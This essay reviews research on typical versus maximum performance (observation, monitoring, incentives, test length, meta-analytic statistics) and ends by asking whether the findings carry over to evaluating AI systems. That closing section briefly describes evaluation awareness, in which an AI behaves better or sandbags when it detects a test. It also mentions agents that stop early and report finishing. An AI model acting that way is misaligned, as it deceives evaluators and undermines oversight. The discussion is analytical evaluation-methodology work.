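No true correlation can exceed 1, so either chance raised the observed .73 or the reliability estimates are a little too low. Raising the reliabilities of the unwatched periods just enough to bring 1.03 down to 1 hardly changes the other figures, which become .89 and .71. If the students really ranked the same before and after the visit, their watched scores should correlate equally with both periods, and it is unclear why they don't. The data therefore support only a range for the correlation between watched and unwatched performance,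 from about .7 to .9.

Even the bottom of that range is well above the .42 from the 2012 meta-analysis. We would expect a closer match here, since the students did the same task at the same desk within two hours, while a cashier's conditions change over a month, with broken scanners, slow days or a sore shoulder. The laboratory result suggests that five minutes of observation can give a fairly good idea of ordinary work when nothing changes except that someone is watching, but few employers can keep everything else the same.

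The result may also depend on the task. Klehe and Anderson expect it to apply mainly to repetitive, detailed work that people find uninteresting. Hardware enthusiasts might have searched just as hard without an observer in the room.

### Observers who make people worse

An observer can also lower performance. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of other people strengthens whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on a well-practiced task, so people do better (*social facilitation*), but it is often wrong on an unfamiliar task, so they do worse (*social inhibition*). An experienced cashier might scan faster with her supervisor beside her, while a cashier in her first week might enter the wrong code.

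Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels (2007), in *Social facilitation and inhibition during maximum versus typical performance situation*, applied this idea to the distinction between typical and maximum performance. They found that maximum conditions can hinder people on a task they consider difficult or have not learned well enough. A Macmillan psychology textbook cites the work when discussing the role of confidence. Being observed harms performance more when people receive negative feedback just before a test, and the harm shrinks or disappears when researchers make them feel very confident.

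This creates a problem of definition, because a nervous beginner's score under the three conditions counts as her maximum performance even if she does better alone. The conditions describe how researchers test her and don't guarantee that the result is her best. So a manager who wants to know what a new cashier can do should probably let her practice first, and might look at how she does when nobody is timing her.

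Social facilitation could also explain the price search results. If being watched helped students who knew what they were doing and hindered those who didn't, the spread of scores would grow and the knowledge test would predict them better, and both happened. But the confidence scores are evidence against this explanation. Confident students should have gained most from being watched, yet confidence became a weaker predictor, and its slope stayed about the same or fell.

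Researchers disagree about which tasks people do worse in the presence of others. *Socially alerted cognition evoked by a confederate's mere presence* (2019) reports that people did chains of mental arithmetic faster, with few errors, when an attentive person who did not evaluate them was present than when they were alone. The gain was larger on the more demanding version. This looks like the opposite of what Zajonc predicted, but most adults have practiced arithmetic for years, so even the demanding version may have been familiar.

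The experiment also hints at what an observer changes, because the gain came from the slowest answers getting faster, while the rest changed less. Suppose Dev usually takes three seconds to scan and place an item, but once a minute his attention lapses and he loses ten seconds. If a colleague's presence prevents the lapses, his average speed rises by a fifth even though his hands move no faster. Similarly, in the price search, an observer increased time on task more clearly than the rate of clicking.

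### Awareness of being evaluated

An observer usually keeps the worker company and can also judge the results. *Social loafing and social facilitation* (1989) describes an experiment that varied company and evaluation separately. Sixty-four students solved computer mazes either alone or beside someone who played on another computer, and their scores either could or could not be traced to them. Performance depended on the other person's presence, the complexity of the maze, and what the students expected to follow from their scores. So the effects of observation do not all come from knowing that someone is evaluating the result.

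Being identifiable matters most in groups, where people may do less because nobody can tell who did what (*social loafing*). In a separate experiment, Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *The moderating influence of personality and culture on social loafing*, compared situations that encouraged loafing with ones that discouraged it, under both typical and maximum conditions. People were more motivated under maximum conditions and in situations that discouraged loafing. The size of one effect also depended on the other, which the researchers took as a sign that theories of social loafing and of typical and maximum performance overlap. That makes sense if maximum conditions work partly by making each person's contribution visible, as timing a cashier alone does.

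Personality still made a difference in that experiment. Conscientious and agreeable people were more motivated, as were people who scored high on collectivism, the tendency to put a group's interests before one's own. People's willingness to accept differences in power also changed their reactions, in ways the researchers had not expected. An observer's effect on effort may therefore vary between workforces.

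Awareness can matter even when the instruction and the duration stay fixed. *The effects of competition and the presence of an audience* reports on 32 recreational weightlifters who tried to bench-press as much as they could in a single lift alongside other lifters, in competition with them, and in front of an audience. Results in competition and with an audience both differed significantly from results alongside others. The test was about as short as a test can be, and everyone knew the aim was to lift as much as possible, but an audience still changed the result. This suggests that asking for a person's best over a short time isn't enough to determine how much effort she makes.

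In ordinary jobs, the most common way to make people aware of evaluation is *electronic performance monitoring*, which covers anything from keystroke counts to a checkout scanner's log. Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that monitored workers were under more stress. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), reported that workers responded more positively when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

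Carroll (2006) had reached a more favorable conclusion in a smaller field of research, finding that more monitoring went with better performance. But Carroll looked at monitoring as a way of giving feedback. A cashier who learns each Friday that she is slow with produce codes can study them, and would then scan faster even if she forgot during her shifts that she was being monitored. Because the benefit would come from the information, Carroll's result suggests that monitoring can be useful when employers tell workers how they did, but it doesn't show that awareness of evaluation raises effort.

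Monitoring by software that runs all year differs from the price search, in which five minutes of observation by an experimenter raised output by a third. Workers may stop noticing the software, nobody asks them to do their best, and they couldn't keep up their maximum for a year anyway. These differences could explain why the two results seem to conflict. The simplest reading is that months of knowing they are monitored isn't enough to move workers from typical to maximum performance.

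Cashiers in the supermarket studies who knew that the registers logged their speed might have worked unusually hard on ordinary shifts, which would have made the records a poor measure of typical performance. The monitoring research makes that less likely. But even if the average effect is zero, monitoring could make some cashiers speed up and others slow down from stress, which would change their ranking.

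A supervisor who walks past is more like the experimenter than the software. Klehe and Anderson think supervisors may mostly see people at their maximum. They also think the effect is probably stronger at work than in their laboratory, because a supervisor's opinion can affect a career. Their experiment supports one explanation for why supervisors' ratings of the cashiers matched the timed carts more closely than they matched the register records.

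### Instructions and incentives

It is hard to verify that people accept an instruction to do their best, so one approach is to change what the instruction covers. Mangos, LaHuis and colleagues (2007), in *A Multiple-Task Measurement Framework for Assessing Maximum-Typical Performance*, gave people a complex task with several parts. They told one group to maximize a different part in each of four blocks, and another group to treat every part as equally important. The researchers scored each part by the area under its curve of performance over time.

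They counted performance on the prioritized part as maximum and performance on the other parts as typical, and concluded that the method could sustain maximum performance over time. The design has an advantage, because the same people know throughout that researchers are recording them, and only the instruction changes. But people told to concentrate on one part will neglect the rest. Suppose a store tells Chloe to scan as fast as possible and not to worry about chatting to customers. She will chat less than usual, so the difference in her courtesy under the two instructions will overstate the difference between her best and her usual courtesy. The group that gave all parts equal priority is a better guide to ordinary work.

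Another approach is to offer a reward. Psychologists have tried this mostly with intelligence tests, to find out whether people give their best when they have nothing to gain. For more than a decade, the standard answer came from a meta-analysis by Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, which they have since retracted. It reported that incentives raised scores by .64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points, and by more among people with low initial scores.

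Almost a quarter of the data came from a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist. It claimed that record albums, tickets to sporting events and portable radios raised IQ scores. A federal investigation had found in 1987 that Breuning fabricated results in other work, and the journal eventually retracted this study too. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), when Duckworth and her colleagues removed the study from their analysis, the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. But all four of their tests now showed strong evidence of *publication bias*, which arises when journals publish studies that find an effect more readily than studies that don't. Once they adjusted for this bias, the effect was no longer significant. They withdrew the whole article, although the problem did not affect its other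 half, a study that followed people over time.

The psychologist Russell Warne had asked one journal to retract Breuning's study and the other to attach a warning to the meta-analysis so that it could be corrected. *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025) gives revised figures of .47 without Breuning's data and .16, or 2.4 IQ points, after the adjustment for publication bias. Warne infers that most people try hard enough on an intelligence test even when little depends on it. He has an interest in that conclusion, as chief scientist of a company that sells an online IQ test, but newer experiments also support it. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported in 2022 that money raised scores by about 2.5 IQ points across three experiments and that larger payments did not produce larger gains. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* describes a similar experiment with 99 adults,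 in which payment raised the effort they reported but had no significant effect on their scores.

In all these experiments, an incentive might fail to raise scores because it barely changes effort or because effort barely changes scores. Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, tried to separate the two. He first noticed a flaw in the usual evidence, the correlation between people's scores and how hard they say they tried. People seem to judge their effort partly by how well they think they did. Among 393 adults who took a timed reasoning test, effort reported afterwards correlated .24 with scores, but the effort they said beforehand they would make correlated only .03.

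He then gave 500 adults a test in which they imagined folding and unfolding paper. Before they took a second version, he offered a random half of them £2 for beating their first score by at least one item. To estimate the effect of effort, Bates used an *instrumental variable* analysis, which in its simplest form divides the incentive's effect on scores by its effect on effort. For example, if a reward raises effort by .20 standard deviations and scores by .10, the estimate is that one standard deviation of effort raises scores by .50 standard deviations. The calculation is valid only if the reward affects scores through effort alone.

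The £2 reward raised intended effort by .18, and the estimated effect of effort on scores was .04, which was not significant. A further experiment with 1,237 people also raised effort, by .17, and put the effect of effort on scores at .27. Bates describes this result as a replication and concludes that effort appears unable to raise basic ability. That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because the 95% confidence interval in the larger experiment runs from −.07 to .62. Effort might have no effect on scores or a large one. The reward changed scores very little (.17 × .27, or about .05 standard deviations), but it also raised effort only slightly.

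These volunteers also had little room to try harder. Bates's 393 adults were offered no reward for a good score, yet their reported effort averaged 21.6 on a scale that appears to end at 25. Klehe and Anderson's software recorded what people did as they worked, but nobody recorded what these volunteers did during the test. Someone hoping for £2 may sincerely intend to try harder and then work much as before.

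Kyllonen and Kell's claim that trying harder raises ability scores therefore looks less secure for reasoning tests than it did in 2018. It may still hold for tasks where output depends directly on how long and how steadily people work. Segal's payments raised some people's scores on a test of fast matching, and an observer's presence raised output in the price search. A cashier who hurries will usually scan more items, but someone who can't picture a folded sheet of paper may not manage it by trying harder. If this is right, the gap between typical and maximum performance should be larger for scanning than for reasoning.

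Laboratory experiments may also understate how much effort matters at work. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that ability mattered more than motivation in training and in laboratory tasks, but the two mattered about equally for performance on the job. They also found that measures of people's motivation at the time predicted performance better than measures of their general motivation. That fits the price search, where students' unwatched performance depended more on how long they spent on the task than on how much they had said they enjoyed it.

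### Duration

The third condition, a short test, has the least experimental evidence. None of these experiments varied the length of the task while keeping awareness and instructions the same. In Klehe and Anderson's data, effort fell as time passed, with time on task dropping from 71% before the visit to 59% after it. Yet output rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.70 prices per minute, because the students were getting better at searching. A longer period can thus reduce effort while improving performance, which complicates any comparison between a short test and a long shift.

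Their evidence on persistence is weaker than it looks. Clicking slowed over each unwatched period but stayed steady while the experimenter watched. But they sampled the unwatched clicks every ten minutes and the watched clicks every minute. Few people tire noticeably in five minutes, so clicking might have stayed just as steady over any five unwatched minutes. To show that evaluation keeps people going, the experimenter would have had to stay for the full 45 minutes.

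A test can also be too short. Five minutes suits a task made of many small steps, but Klehe and Anderson warn that it may not be enough for tasks such as complex puzzles, where each attempt takes longer. A programmer who needs half an hour to understand a problem can't show her best in five minutes, however hard she tries. Comparing studies of different lengths doesn't help much to determine how long a test should be, because the studies also differ in their tasks and measures, and the 2012 meta-analysis found no meaningful effect of duration on the correlation.

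### An experiment that varies all three

No experiment described here varied awareness, instructions and duration separately, and apparently no published experiment has. In the price search, all three changed at once when the experimenter walked in, and the instruction to work hard was only implied. Klehe and Anderson did not ask the students whether they felt evaluated, because the question would have spoiled the next period. Work since 2020 has mostly examined one condition at a time, as Ravid and Bates did. The University of Giessen's *Typical vs. maximum performance*, an undated page on Klehe's research, describes empirical validation of the distinction as "still scarce".

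The missing experiment would need eight groups, one for each combination of watched or unwatched, told or not told to do their best, and five minutes or two hours. With about 200 people in total, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of .40 standard deviations from any one condition. They would need about 800 to find out whether one condition works only in combination with another, if adding the second condition changed the first one's effect by .40 standard deviations.

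The theory's main claims are about how workers rank against each other, and testing those claims takes even more people. To detect a rise like the one in the knowledge test's correlation, from .33 to .50, researchers would need about 370 people in each of the two groups they compared. They could use fewer by testing the same people under several combinations of the conditions in random order, but someone who has just been observed may not go back to working as she would unobserved.

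## How strong the link is across studies: meta-analyses from 2012

The correlation between typical and maximum performance varies across studies. It was .18 for Lim and Ployhart's combat teams, .34 for Klehe and Latham's students, and .49 and .65 for the price searchers. Correlations from small samples vary widely by chance, and averaging many of them reduces that variation. Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman averaged the correlations from many studies in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* and got .42. No later meta-analysis seems to have re-estimated the correlation.

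The correlation of .42 is reported as ρ (rho), which meta-analysts in this field normally use for a correlation they have corrected for measurement error. They use r for the observed correlation. Random error in a short test should therefore not be the reason the figure is so far below 1, provided the reliabilities used in the correction were about right.

Supervisors' ratings are the hardest case because their reliability depends on why they were collected. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* reports an observed agreement between supervisors on overall performance of .45 for administrative ratings and .61 for research ratings. Suppose two studies have the same true correlation of .42 and a perfect measure of maximum performance. The observed correlation will be .42 × √.45, or .28, in the study with administrative ratings and .33 in the one with research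 ratings. An analyst who corrects both with the traditional reliability of .52 will get .39 and .45. These corrected correlations differ slightly even though the true correlations are the same, but both are well below 1.

### An average over unlike studies

Beus and Whitman also looked for *moderators*, which are features of the studies that go with a higher or lower correlation. Three of those they tested concerned time, and none made a meaningful difference. This counts slightly against the theory, in which a short test is one of the three conditions for maximum performance. If people perform better under test partly because they don't have to sustain the effort, longer tests should agree more closely with daily work.

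But the studies may not have covered enough of the range. Even a two-day test is short compared with four months of ordinary work.

The correlation between maximum and typical performance varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting, so a single average is a poor guide to any one workplace. If the true correlation were .25 in half the studies and .59 in the other half, the average would be .42, although no study had that value. If two workers took a test of maximum performance, the one who did better would also do better in daily work 58% of the time at a correlation of .25, and 70% of the time at .59. A supermarket would want the correlation for a simple task in a real store, with performance measured by output records.

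Even separate figures for each moderator can mislead, because the moderators overlap. Laboratory studies tend to score output, while studies of people at work tend to use supervisors' ratings. In the data that Van Iddekinge and colleagues collected on ability and motivation, use of a laboratory setting correlated .57 with use of an objective measure across samples. If studies of typical and maximum performance have the same overlap, a difference that seems to come from the setting may come from the measure, or the reverse.

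### Does a *d* of .93 show a strong distinction?

In a note to their article, Beus and Whitman convert the correlation of .42 into a *d* of .93 and say this confirms a strong distinction between typical and maximum performance. The arithmetic is right, but a larger *d* here means a stronger correlation between the two, and therefore a weaker distinction.

*d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, in standard deviations. The usual conversion from a correlation is

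d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives .84/.91, or .93. It answers the question of how far apart two equally large groups would be on one variable if membership of the groups correlated .42 with it. By the convention that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed, a *d* of .80 or more is large.

A large *d* between two groups does show that the groups are distinct. But the groups here are high and low scorers on one measure of performance, and *d* is the gap between them on the other. If people who do well under test are far ahead in daily work, the two kinds of performance are closely related. The conversion makes this plain at other values:

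| Correlation between typical and maximum performance | *d* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| .10 | .20 |
| .42 | .93 |
| .80 | 2.67 |
| 1 | Infinite |

The note's reasoning implies that two measures would be infinitely distinct if they ranked everyone identically and not distinct at all if they were unrelated. This mistake does not affect the article's main conclusion, because the case for a meaningful distinction rests on how far the correlation of .42 falls below 1. The article fairly describes the association as moderate.

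### Which way the flaws push the estimate

A meta-analysis can average out chance, but a flaw that most of its studies share will still be there in the average. Sackett judged in 2007 that few studies had met his requirements for a fair comparison. The likely effects of falling short of them, and of some other flaws, are:

| Feature of a study | Effect on the correlation |
|---|---|
| Random error that the analyst has not fully corrected | Too low |
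| The test covers one task and the daily measure covers the whole job | Too low |
| The two measures use different methods, such as an assessment center and a supervisor's rating | Too low |
| Months pass between the two measurements | Too low |
| The same people rate both performances | Too high |
| Both figures come from one record, as the best day and the average | Too high |
| People don't try hard in the test, or feel observed in daily work | Usually too high |
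| Workers use different equipment or work different shifts | Either |

The difference in breadth can have a large effect on the correlation. Suppose cashiers' speed on a test cart correlates .60 with their speed on ordinary shifts, and speed accounts for half the variance in supervisors' ratings of their overall work. If the other half reflects something unrelated to the test, such as courtesy, the test will correlate .60 × √.50, or .42, with the ratings. Taking .42 as the correlation between maximum and typical performance would understate the correlation for speed, which is .60.

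Weak test conditions usually make the link between maximum and typical performance look stronger than it is. If workers treat a "maximum" test as ordinary work, the study measures typical performance twice, and the two results should agree well. The results should also agree well if workers know that someone is recording their ordinary shifts and work hard throughout. Few studies had a manipulation check, so nobody can say how often this happened.

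Differences in equipment between stores can raise the correlation as well as lower it, if each cashier takes the test on her own register. Everyone in a store with new scanners will then be faster both on the test and in everyday work, so the two speeds will correlate even if scanning skill affects neither.

More of these flaws lower the correlation than raise it, so a comparison without them would probably usually give more than .42. The price search supports this, since little changed there apart from the experimenter's visit, and the corrected correlations were between about .7 and .9. The cashier study is evidence against it, because it met most of Sackett's requirements and still found only a slight relation. But it compared a few minutes of work with ordinary shifts in 12 supermarket chains, where many things besides effort could vary.

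### What .42 means for a manager

The correlation of .42 means that the two measures share 18% of their variance (.42 squared). For most practical purposes, the relation is stronger than that percentage suggests. A manager choosing between two cashiers, for example, wants to know how often the test will pick the better one.

If both speeds follow normal distributions and have the usual straight-line relation (together, a bivariate normal distribution), the chance that the better of two people on one measure is also better on the other is

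½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For .42 this gives .50 + .14, or 64%. A coin would be right half the time.

The cashiers' two speeds correlated more weakly, and .20 can serve as an illustration of a slight relation. The last column shows the .71 from the toy model in which ability and motivation vary equally and the test removes all differences in motivation:

| | r = .20 | r = .42 | r = .71 |
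|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 4% | 18% | 50% |
| The better of two people on the test is also better in daily work | 56% | 64% | 75% |
| Average daily performance of the top fifth on the test, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Share of the top fifth on the test who are in the top fifth in daily work | 28% | 39% | 57% |

If test scores were unrelated to daily work, 20% of the people in the top fifth on the test would also be in the top fifth in daily work. At a correlation of .42, the share is nearly 40%, so most of the top scorers are still outside the top fifth in daily work.

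The third row shows what a store gains by choosing cashiers on the test. The top fifth on any normally distributed measure average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying that by the correlation between the test and daily work gives their average in daily work, also in standard deviations. If ordinary speeds have a standard deviation of 2 items a minute, the top fifth of cashiers on the test will be about 1.2 items a minute faster than average in daily work. A store that knew everyone's true daily speed could pick a group that was 2.8 items a minute faster, so choosing on the test gets the store 42% of the possible gain. This is useful if the store needs ten fast cashiers for the holidays, because errors about individuals partly cancel out in a group.

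The test forecasts one person's ordinary speed poorly. Suppose ordinary speeds average 17 items a minute, with a standard deviation of 2, and Chloe scores one standard deviation above the mean on the test. The best forecast of her ordinary speed is 17 + .42 × 2, or 17.8, with a 95% range of 14.3 to 21.4. Without the test, the range would be 13.1 to 20.9. The test moves the range up a little and narrows it by only 9%.

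These figures also assume an error-free test, because .42 is a corrected correlation. If the test cart has a reliability of .64, the correlation with true daily performance falls to .42 × √.64, or .34. The chance of picking the better of two cashiers then falls from 64% to 61%.

### How much motivation would have to vary

In the toy model where a test removes all differences in motivation, a correlation of .42 between maximum and typical performance requires motivation to have nearly five times the variance of ability. If ability has a variance of 1 and motivation has a variance of m, the correlation is 1/√(1 + m), so m is 1/.42² − 1, or about 4.7. Motivation would then account for 82% of the variance in typical performance.

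Data from Van Iddekinge and colleagues give some idea of whether the variance in motivation could be 4.7 times the variance in ability. In 28 samples of people at work, they found corrected correlations with job performance of .31 for cognitive ability and .33 for motivation. For a ratio of 4.7, motivation would have to correlate .31 × √4.7, or .67, with performance, which is about twice what they found. The gap is larger if the model allows for the small correlation of .07 between ability and motivation, because it then needs a ratio of about 6.5.

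The comparison is an imperfect test of the theory. Most samples in the full meta-analysis used measures of motivation as a general trait, such as the need to achieve, which predicted performance less well than measures of motivation at the time (.23 against .37). Van Iddekinge and his colleagues remark that surprisingly few studies have measured effort directly, particularly at work. Ability in Sackett's sense also includes knowledge and practiced skill, which a cognitive test captures only in part. This makes ability look less important than it is, so fuller measures of effort and skill would push the ratio in opposite directions.

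A ratio near five is conceivable for a job that people learn quickly, such as cashiering. It is much harder to believe as an average across studies that include leadership and other complex work, where people differ widely in skill.

The ratio also depends on the assumption that a test removes every difference in effort, and the experiments found nothing of the kind. Changing the assumption changes what .42 requires:

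| Assumption about the test | What a correlation of .42 then requires |
|---|---|
| Differences in effort disappear | Motivation varies 4.7 times as much as ability |
| The same people still try harder, but differences in effort are half their usual size | Impossible, because the correlation can't fall below .94 |
| Differences in effort are half their usual size, and different people try harder | Motivation varies 2.5 times as much as ability |
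| Test and daily work each add to ability something of their own, in equal amounts | Each addition varies 1.4 times as much as ability |

The second row counts most against the theory. If a test only shrinks the usual differences in effort, the people who usually try hardest still have an advantage, so test scores closely track daily performance. To lower the correlation to .42 this way, the test would have to shrink these differences to less than a twentieth of their usual size. But in the price search, time on task varied as much during the visit as before it.

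So a smaller spread of effort is unlikely to be the main reason for a correlation as low as .42. The last row is more plausible. Some influences affect only the test, such as nerves or an unfamiliar machine, and others affect only daily work, such as shifts, fatigue, broken equipment and the willingness to work hard when nobody is looking. Motivation can be one of these influences without explaining the whole gap. If both settings contribute equally, the influences in each need only 1.4 times the variance of ability, compared with 4.7 times if they are all in one setting.

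People's reactions to testing could also change their ranking, as in the third row. A cashier who works steadily all year may resent being timed, while a colleague who coasts through her shifts may enjoy the competition. To explain the .42 correlation, researchers would need to measure effort in both settings and check whether the same people try hardest in each.

### Ability and motivation at work, in training and in the laboratory

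Beus and Whitman found that ability and openness to experience were both more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. The theory predicts the result for ability. The result for openness is more surprising, because a personality trait might seem likely to be more strongly related to typical performance. Openness overlaps with typical intellectual engagement, though, and people who like ideas tend to know more, so some of its relation to maximum performance may be due to knowledge. The main findings include no trait that was more strongly related to typical performance, so they support the theory's claim about ability better than its claim about motivation.

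Van Iddekinge and colleagues offer a second, less direct test. They treat training and laboratory studies as closer to maximum performance, because both tend to be short and people in them tend to be motivated, and they treat measures of job performance as mostly typical. The correlations below include corrections for measurement error and range restriction. The last column divides the variance that ability and motivation explain together:

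| Setting | Samples | Ability and performance | Motivation and performance | Share due to ability and to motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 28 | .31 | .33 | 50% and 50% |
| Training | 15 | .45 | .15 | 83% and 17% |
| Laboratory | 17 | .59 | .37 | 71% and 29% |

The shares for ability and motivation fit the theory, and Van Iddekinge and his colleagues count them as support for it, but the correlations fit less well. If people differ less in motivation when they are being tested, motivation should correlate less with performance. Its correlation was lower in training than on the job, but slightly higher in the laboratory. Ability's share rose in the laboratory only because ability's correlation with performance rose more than motivation's did.

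When the researchers analyzed setting and type of measure together, motivation was more strongly related to performance in laboratories than elsewhere, however performance was measured. Ability was more strongly correlated with performance when the measures were objective, such as scores on a task. The setting made no significant difference to that correlation once they accounted for the type of measure.

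Differences in study design could explain the first result. Laboratory studies more often measured effort at the time, which predicts performance better than a general trait does. Experimenters can also deliberately create differences in motivation, for example by giving people goals of different difficulty, and a task set up that way is hardly a test of maximum performance. Settings and measures also overlap so much that an analysis of a few dozen samples can't separate their effects with much confidence.

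The second result also needs care, because objective measures differ widely. In this meta-analysis, ability correlated .51 with objective measures and .32 with subjective ones. In the employment service's studies, however, ability predicted production records less well than it predicted supervisors' ratings. A score on a laboratory task and a month of output are both objective, but only the first comes from a standard task that everyone does under the same conditions. The gap between objective and subjective measures may therefore reflect the difference between maximum and typical performance, which the analysis was supposed to isolate.

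Training is also a doubtful example of maximum performance. A trainee takes the final examination at full effort, but her score depends on how much she studied in the preceding weeks, when nobody was timing her. Training also comes at the start of a job. Van Iddekinge and his colleagues cite evidence that ability matters relatively more at that stage and motivation relatively more later. Ability could therefore dominate in training because the work is new, even if trainees differ in effort as much as experienced workers do.

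## Whether the result carries over from workers to AI systems

Companies and governments use tests to judge what an AI system will do once people start using it. The research on workers suggests a simple argument against relying on them:

- Testers examine AI systems under conditions like those of maximum performance.
- In people, maximum and typical performance are only moderately related, with an average correlation of .42.
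- Test scores are therefore weak evidence of an AI system's behavior in use.

Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in print, and no published paper appears to apply Sackett's studies to AI. The closest precedent is in *Defining intelligence*, where Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define artificial intelligence as a system's "maximal capacity" to complete a new, standardized task (quoted in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Like Cronbach, they define intelligence by best performance. *AI Evaluation* (2014) lists best-case, average-case and worst-case performance, but these summarize results over a set of problems and don't depend on whether anyone is being tested.

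Researchers who study language models more often use the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between *competence*, the knowledge behind a capacity, and *performance*, the behavior an observer sees. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well without competence by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Both students are taking a test, so this distinction is different from the one between maximum and typical performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Chomsky's distinction to warn against two opposite errors: reading human tendencies into a system's output too easily, and dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human. Applying the findings about workers to AI systems risks the first error if it assumes that these systems have something like effort to hold back.

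### Capability and propensity

A *capability* is what an AI system can do under favorable conditions. A *propensity* is what it tends to do when several courses are open to it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, make both ideas more exact by comparing them to the fragility of a glass, which is a fact about what would happen if something hit it. They write

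p(v | π, θ)

for the probability of a behavior v, given the features of the situation (π) and the properties of the system (θ). To measure a capability, a tester makes the task harder, for example by adding digits to a sum, and records how the probability of a right answer falls. To measure a propensity, she changes the incentives. She might vary how well a user justifies a harmful request, or whether anything in the prompt suggests monitoring, and record how often the system complies.

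On this account, a single test score measures neither maximum nor typical performance. If a system solves 62.5% of a set of math problems, the figure doesn't show which features of the problems made it fail, so it gives little basis for predicting results on a different set.

Capability and propensity resemble the Army's can-do and will-do criteria. As with those criteria, the distinction does not match the one between test and use, because testers can measure both capability and propensity, and both affect what a system does in use.

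### Do tests of AI systems meet the three conditions?

The table compares workers and AI systems on the three conditions for maximum performance. A fourth row covers *elicitation*, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts that testers use to get a system's best result.

| Condition | Workers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of evaluation | Strong in the test, weak on ordinary days | Possible in both settings, with effects in either direction |
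| Instruction to do well | Mainly in the test | Usual in both settings |
| Short duration | Prevents boredom and fatigue | Limits how many steps can go wrong |
| Elicitation | Nearly the same equipment in both settings | Often very different in the two settings |

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition, stated or detectable, that someone is testing it. In the theory about workers, people try harder when they know they are being evaluated. In an AI system, this awareness could have at least three effects. It might raise the score, for instance if the system checks its answers more carefully. It might improve the system's conduct, so that a test for harmful behavior finds less of it than users will encounter. Or it might lead the system to underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The test score would then be a poor measure of maximum performance, and the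 system could be more capable in use than in the test.

A system's awareness that it is being tested makes the results misleading only if that awareness differs between the test and ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness caused by the task itself from awareness caused by the surroundings, such as an artificial-looking file system. If real users also set a task that looks like a test, the system will probably suspect a test in both settings, so the results may still be representative. For comparison, the institute collected records of its own staff's ordinary use of a coding assistant.

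An instruction to do well separates tests from everyday work much less for AI systems than for cashiers. A cashier is told to scan as fast as she can in a test but not at the start of each ordinary sale, whereas nearly every use of a language model begins with a request. Users' requests are often vaguer than testers', so a system may fail in everyday use because it misinterpreted a request, which has nothing to do with effort.

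A short test ends before a cashier gets bored or tired. There is no reason to expect a language model to get bored, but the length of a task still matters because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than that. Still, a tester who uses only short tasks could badly overestimate how well the system handles long ones. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that tasks that run for a long time, or involve people or large systems, are among the hardest to simulate.

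Tests of AI systems most resemble tests of maximum performance in how the tester elicits the system's answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a tester can vary, including the wording of the prompt, the system's settings, its tools and how much computing it may use. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a system solves a problem on 30% of attempts and the tester counts any success in ten independent tries, the system will pass 97% of the time, but a user who asks once will get the right answer 30% of the time. Counting any success is like measuring a worker by her best day on record, and it has the same drawback, since the maximum rises with the number of tries.

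But some tests elicit less of a system's ability than ordinary use does. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the complaint that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while the models they are compared with do not. A company that has spent months adapting a system to its work may see better results than any public test found. So the argument's opening premise is true of only some tests, and readers can't tell which ones unless the testers report in detail how they elicited the system's performance.

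### What could stand in for motivation?

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli's theory depends on differences in motivation. For AI systems, other people partly make Campbell's three choices. The user's request mostly determines the direction of effort, and the operator determines much of its level by deciding how much computing each answer may use. Persistence depends more on the system itself, since an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) may stop early and report that it has finished.

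The incentives in Voudouris and colleagues' account are another possible counterpart to workers' motivation. They include whether refusing would seem to disappoint the user and whether anyone seems to be watching. Like motivation in people, these features can change what a system attempts without changing what it is able to do. But they vary from one conversation to the next, while the theory about workers concerns lasting differences between individuals. Applying the theory to AI systems would require showing that they differ in what they attempt and that testing reduces those differences. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes research on motivation or needs in AI as still sparse.

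Even in people, there is little direct evidence that testing evens out effort.

### Ranking systems, predicting an average and predicting rare events

The conclusion that test scores are weak evidence of behavior in use could refer to three different predictions. A company choosing between systems wants to predict which will do best. Once it has chosen, it wants to predict how often that system will get things right. A regulator may want to predict whether the system will ever do something disastrous.

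The correlation of .42 among workers concerns ranking, so it bears only on the choice between systems. Nobody has an equally good estimate for AI systems, and one would be hard to get because, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, populations of AI systems are small and their members highly correlated. Developers often build a new model from an older one or train it on another model's output. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of .42 between test scores and results in use across 12 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −.20 to .80. If they came from four families whose members behave almost identically, she would effectively have only four cases, and the interval would run from −.91 to .98.

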